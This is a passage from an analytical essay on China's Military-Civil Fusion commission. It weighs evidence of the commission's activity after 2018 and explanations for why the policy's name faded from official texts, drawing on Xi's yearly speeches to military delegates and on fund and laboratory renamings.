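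The funds also show why this kind of measure can't isolate the commission's effect. Four of the seven date from 2016, before the commission existed. The government had been easing private companies into defence work since at least 2012, and local officials had their own reasons to attract high-tech industry. A national measure would include all of this, along with any growth in China's technology sector that would have happened anyway.

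To isolate the commission's effect, a researcher would need a comparison group that its decisions didn't reach, such as provinces or industries where the reforms started later. But the commission's authority covered the whole country from the beginning, and the provinces set up their own commissions at around the same time. The demonstration zones, as test sites, might offer a better comparison, but the leadership may well have chosen places where cooperation was already strong, and these would probably have done better than the rest even without the commission.

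## Evidence of the commission's work after October 2018

No public report of a commission session after 15 October 2018 has turned up. Chinese-language searches find neither a third meeting of the 19th commission nor any of the provincial meetings that local leaders often hold to "convey the spirit" of an important central meeting. An official biography or party chronicle could still mention a later session, and the commission could have met without announcing it.

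The first four sessions took place within 16 months, with gaps of roughly three, five and seven months. A gap of a year would have fitted that trend, but no fifth session had been reported by December 2026. China Daily's *Xi's views on the armed forces* (2019), a July 2019 collection of Xi's statements on military subjects, still took its entry on MCF from the October 2018 session. It would probably have used a newer statement from the commission if Xinhua had published one.

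### The reform commission's missing meeting

Another commission under Xi, the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform, normally publicises its meetings but has held at least one without announcing it. In September 2025 the party's Institute of Party History and Literature said the commission had met seven times since the party congress of October 2022, according to Trivium China's *Top policymaking body goes underground* (2025). State media had announced six of those meetings. Trivium also reports that the institute counted 29 meetings between the 2017 and 2022 congresses, of which state media had announced 27.

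The second discrepancy probably arises because the reform commission was called a "leading group" until March 2018. Under that name it held two publicly reported meetings after the 2017 congress, in November 2017 and January 2018, which together with the 27 later ones make 29. Zhejiang Daily (2024) counted 72 meetings under both names by June 2024, which matches the number announced: 38 before the 2017 congress, 29 between the 2017 and 2022 congresses, and five afterwards. There is therefore evidence of one secret meeting rather than three.

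The reform commission announced more than 70 meetings and apparently hid one. One is enough to prove that a commission chaired by Xi can meet without a readout. Trivium China suspects that the missing meetings dealt with sensitive matters such as economic security, and MCF is surely at least as sensitive. But the reform commission is a poor precedent for a body that would have had to hide every meeting since October 2018.

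The MCF commission may also be meeting less. By September 2025 the reform commission had met seven times in Xi's third term, compared with at least 15 times by the same point in his second. A general slowdown could explain some of the silence after 2022, but not the silence of the previous four years, when the reform commission was meeting about every two months.

### Signs of continuing work

The commission continued to exist, at least formally, after its last reported session. Martinson found references to its office as late as 2022. Shandong's provincial MCF commission was still operating in 2025, Hainan still had an MCF office, and Fujian's government website still listed one. Provinces would probably not keep these bodies if the centre had abandoned the policy, although offices can stay open for years with very little to do.

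Guangdong's general five-year plan of January 2021 has almost nothing on MCF, but an appendix lists a separate "14th Five Year Plan for the Deep Development of MCF" that the province intended to issue. Nobody has published that plan. Martinson concludes that a national plan of the same name "almost certainly" exists. This is a reasonable guess, since the previous planning period had national MCF plans and provinces usually follow the centre's lead. But even if the national plan exists, the commission may not have approved it, because the special plan for science and technology in 2016–20 apparently came from the civilian and military science authorities.

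The National Military-Civil Fusion Industry Investment Fund, set up in 2018, has invested in more than 150 companies, according to The Wire China. Its largest shareholders are the finance ministry and two state-owned arms groups. At least 18 listed companies that took its money have obscured its name in their shareholder reports by deleting the characters for "military-civil fusion" or replacing them with asterisks. Deleting them leaves "National Industry Investment Fund", the name of a fund that doesn't exist in China's company records.

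Research institutions made similar changes. The joint laboratory in Qingdao that fitted underwater gliders with submarine-hunting sensors used to have MCF in its name but is now called the Joint Laboratory for Applied Marine Science and Technology. Martinson reports that it still does military work. A deep-sea research institute in Hainan employs someone whose duties include MCF and protecting classified information.

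Other activity continued publicly under different labels. Takahiro Tsuchiya's *中国・軍民融合発展戦略の新展開* (2024) describes a May 2023 event in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, that introduced arms makers to civilian technology firms, investors and industrial parks. The organisers advertised it as building "integrated" capabilities. The PLA also has a rapid-response unit for buying commercial technology. Kania's *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023) reports that the unit started in Shenzhen in 2017, spread to Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi, and supported projects ranging from COVID response to drone swarms. Its growth is evidence that the policy continued, but it does not show that the MCF commission was directing the unit, which answers to the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm.

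### Xi's speeches to the military delegates

Every March, Xi speaks to the PLA and armed police delegates at the annual session of the national legislature. Though not addressed to the commission, these speeches overlap with its subject and continue through the years in which it has no reported sessions, so they are a good way to follow how Xi's language changed. *Xi Struggles to Keep Military Construction Reform on Course at Two Sessions* (Tang 2025) compares the official press releases from 2013 to 2025.

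| Date | Main subject | AI or "intelligent technology" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2018 | MCF and military innovation | No mention in the English report |
| 12 March 2019 | Meeting the military's goals for 2020 | Not among the themes Tang lists |
| 8 March 2023 | Integrated national strategic system and capabilities | No mention in the Chinese extracts or the English readout |
| 7 March 2024 | Strategic capabilities in emerging fields | Xi called for better coordination of major "intelligent technology" projects |
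| 7 March 2025 | Completing the military's plan for 2021–25 | Not among the themes Tang lists |
| 7 March 2026 | Political loyalty and corruption | No mention in the Chinese or English readout |

In 2018 Xi still used the term MCF freely. Zhao (2018) reported in *Xi urges progress in civil-military reform* that he called MCF crucial to building a world-class military. Xi told officers to share their research resources and to end closed-door research and monopolies.

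A year later, Zhao (2019) reported in *Xi urges military to meet goals* that Xi wanted all-out efforts to achieve the military's 2020 targets on time. According to Tang, Xi also asked for coordination across departments, across fields, and between military and civilian bodies, and for stricter control of money.

Xi devoted his 2023 speech to the same subject under a different name, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", which is the official term for MCF's intended result. In the Chinese extracts posted by Peking University, he calls for good use of national laboratories, faster progress in emerging fields, shared infrastructure, larger national reserves and a defence industry focused on winning wars. Much of this is in keeping with his June 2017 speech.

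The English version, Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing integrated national strategies, strategic capabilities* (2023), is milder. It leaves out the laboratories, and it keeps a call for resilient supply chains but drops the defence industry, which the Chinese sentence was about. It also translates the key phrase differently, as its title shows, so someone searching for the older English wording would miss it.

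The 2024 speech is the only one of the six in which Xi is known to have addressed AI or something close to it. After one delegate spoke about applying AI, Xi discussed four areas: the sea, space, cyberspace and "intelligent technology" (*zhineng keji*), a broad term that would include AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, he asked for major projects in intelligent technology to be better coordinated and for advanced results to be used more, but that sentence of the readout mentions no weapon, company or budget.

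Xinhua's English readout, *Xi stresses deepening reform to comprehensively enhance strategic capabilities in emerging areas* (2024), keeps the first three areas but omits the fourth, and mentions AI only as a delegate's topic. Xinhua also cut a more routine passage on common standards, matching needs and sharing resources, which makes censorship a less likely explanation. This second cut is more relevant to MCF because the passage describes the policy's old methods without using its name.

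In 2025 Xi again addressed deadlines, saying he wanted the military to finish its 2021–25 plan successfully, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for successful conclusion of five-year plan for military development* (2025). Xinhua listed arms production capacity and better use of resources in emerging fields among the delegates' topics.

The 2026 speech was mainly about loyalty and corruption. Xinhua's Chinese readout includes a demand to strengthen *jundi ronghe jiandu*, or integrated military-civilian oversight. *Ronghe* is the "fusion" in MCF, but here Xi was talking about supervising money and major projects, not sharing technology. Xinhua's English account, *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026), omits the phrase.

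### How the term faded

The term "military-civil fusion" (MCF) stayed in official use for at least a year after the commission's last reported session. At its plenum in the autumn of 2019, the party's Central Committee called for faster MCF and for building the integrated national strategic system and capabilities. Liu Jinwei quotes the passage in *全面理解和把握习近平关于推动军民融合深度发展重要论述*.

The term MCF then quickly disappeared from major official documents. The government's annual work report had mentioned it every year since 2014, but the 2020 report did not, as Ho noted at the time in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* Martinson thinks Xi last used the term in public in 2019. The 2016 national five-year plan had used it at least ten times, but the 2021 and 2026 plans did not use it. Xi's report to the 2022 party congress also dropped it.

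The same congress revised the party charter but kept MCF as one of seven strategies that the party promises to carry out. So the term disappeared from the texts that officials write anew each time but stayed in the charter, which they amend.

### Concealment under American pressure

Martinson argues that China hid the policy because discussing it had become too damaging. Liza Tobin, the China director on the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, gave The Wire China a similar explanation. She said American officials chose to talk about MCF a lot more, and "we made it radioactive". Tobin worked for the administration that made this choice, so she has some reason to think it mattered.

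The timing fits this explanation well. Pence and Pompeo attacked MCF in speeches in October 2019 and January 2020, and the term was missing from the 2020 work report. The renamed laboratory and Guangdong's unpublished plan also fit. The asterisks are more ambiguous, because a listed company had a strong commercial reason to hide the fund's name whether or not Beijing told it to. In November 2020 the US government barred Americans from buying shares in 31 companies that it had linked to MCF.

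The party charter is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leadership was hiding the policy, because it still includes MCF and American officials can read it. Perhaps the leadership thought that deleting one of Xi's own strategies would attract more attention than leaving it in. The 2021 five-year plan is a bigger problem for this idea. In a passage that Kania quotes, the plan promised stronger "military-civil overall development planning" in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and several other fields. This wording comes very close to MCF without using the term, and the passage names AI, which the reports of the commission's sessions never did. The leadership therefore seems to have been hiding mainly the policy's label rather than its substance.

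Reports of the commission's sessions also stopped before the party began concealing the MCF label, so the concealment can't explain why they stopped. For about a year, the party promoted MCF openly but published nothing about any new meeting of the commission. Secrecy around MCF predated the American campaign. Kania mentions an MCF strategy outline, reportedly from 2018, that the authorities have never released in full.

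### A change of vocabulary

It is also possible that the leadership simply came to prefer another phrase, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Tsuchiya traces it to Xi's speech at the commission's first session in June 2017, more than two years before Pence's speech, so it was not invented as a cover. Xi used it together with MCF at the 2017 party congress and without MCF at the 2022 one.

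The two phrases never meant quite the same thing, though, because MCF was the method and the integrated system was the result. It is natural to talk more about the result once a policy is established, and the newer phrase also suits a wider agenda, such as the national reserves in the 2023 speech. But an ordinary change of vocabulary doesn't explain why companies put asterisks in their shareholder reports. Most likely both explanations hold, with American pressure making the old term a liability when a respectable replacement was already available.

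### Reform that stalled

Tang, by contrast, infers from the press releases of 2019 and 2025 that Xi had failed to fix the policy's problems in between, because of vested interests in the PLA and the arms industry. The two releases share an unusual number of terms, including bottlenecks, auditing, corruption and coordination between military and civilian bodies, and the later one is more urgent. The removal of a delegate from the military's equipment department also supports this inference. The delegate spoke at the 2023 meeting where Xi promoted the integrated system, and was stripped of the seat before the end of the year.

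Tsuchiya cites a similar complaint in an August 2023 article from the PLA's National Defense University, that the military doesn't know what civilians have and civilians don't know what the military needs. The commission had set out to solve this problem six years earlier.

However, much of Tang's evidence is about how the military manages its own plans and budgets, which is only partly the commission's responsibility. The investment fund and the technology-buying unit are signs of progress, although it has been uneven. Kania judged in 2023 that MCF had made more headway in emerging industries than in traditional arms sectors. Failure also does not explain the missing sessions well, because although it would give officials a reason to publicise fewer meetings, Xi would have a reason to hold more.

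### The official Chinese account

Chinese state media describe MCF in much more ordinary terms than American officials do. Zhao wrote in the state-run China Daily in 2018 that it usually means that the military and the arms industry transfer technology to civilian sectors and that private companies join the military's list of suppliers. The English edition of China's 2019 defence white paper went further and translated MCF as "aligning civil and military endeavors", which Martinson considers a mistranslation.

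It is partly accurate to describe MCF as ordinary. Many countries use private industry to improve their weapons, and Kania notes that parts of MCF openly imitate American programmes. Kania also thinks the Chinese state could force companies to hand over technology, but its policies rely mostly on incentives. Tobin replies that American companies can refuse to take part, while in China the party is above the law.

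In his June 2017 speech to the commission, as published by China Daily, Xi called MCF a key measure to deal with complex security threats and "gain national strategic advantage". The ordinary description of MCF leaves out this strategic purpose. The state newspaper carried the speech in English on its website, so foreign governments had a public source for their concerns about that purpose.
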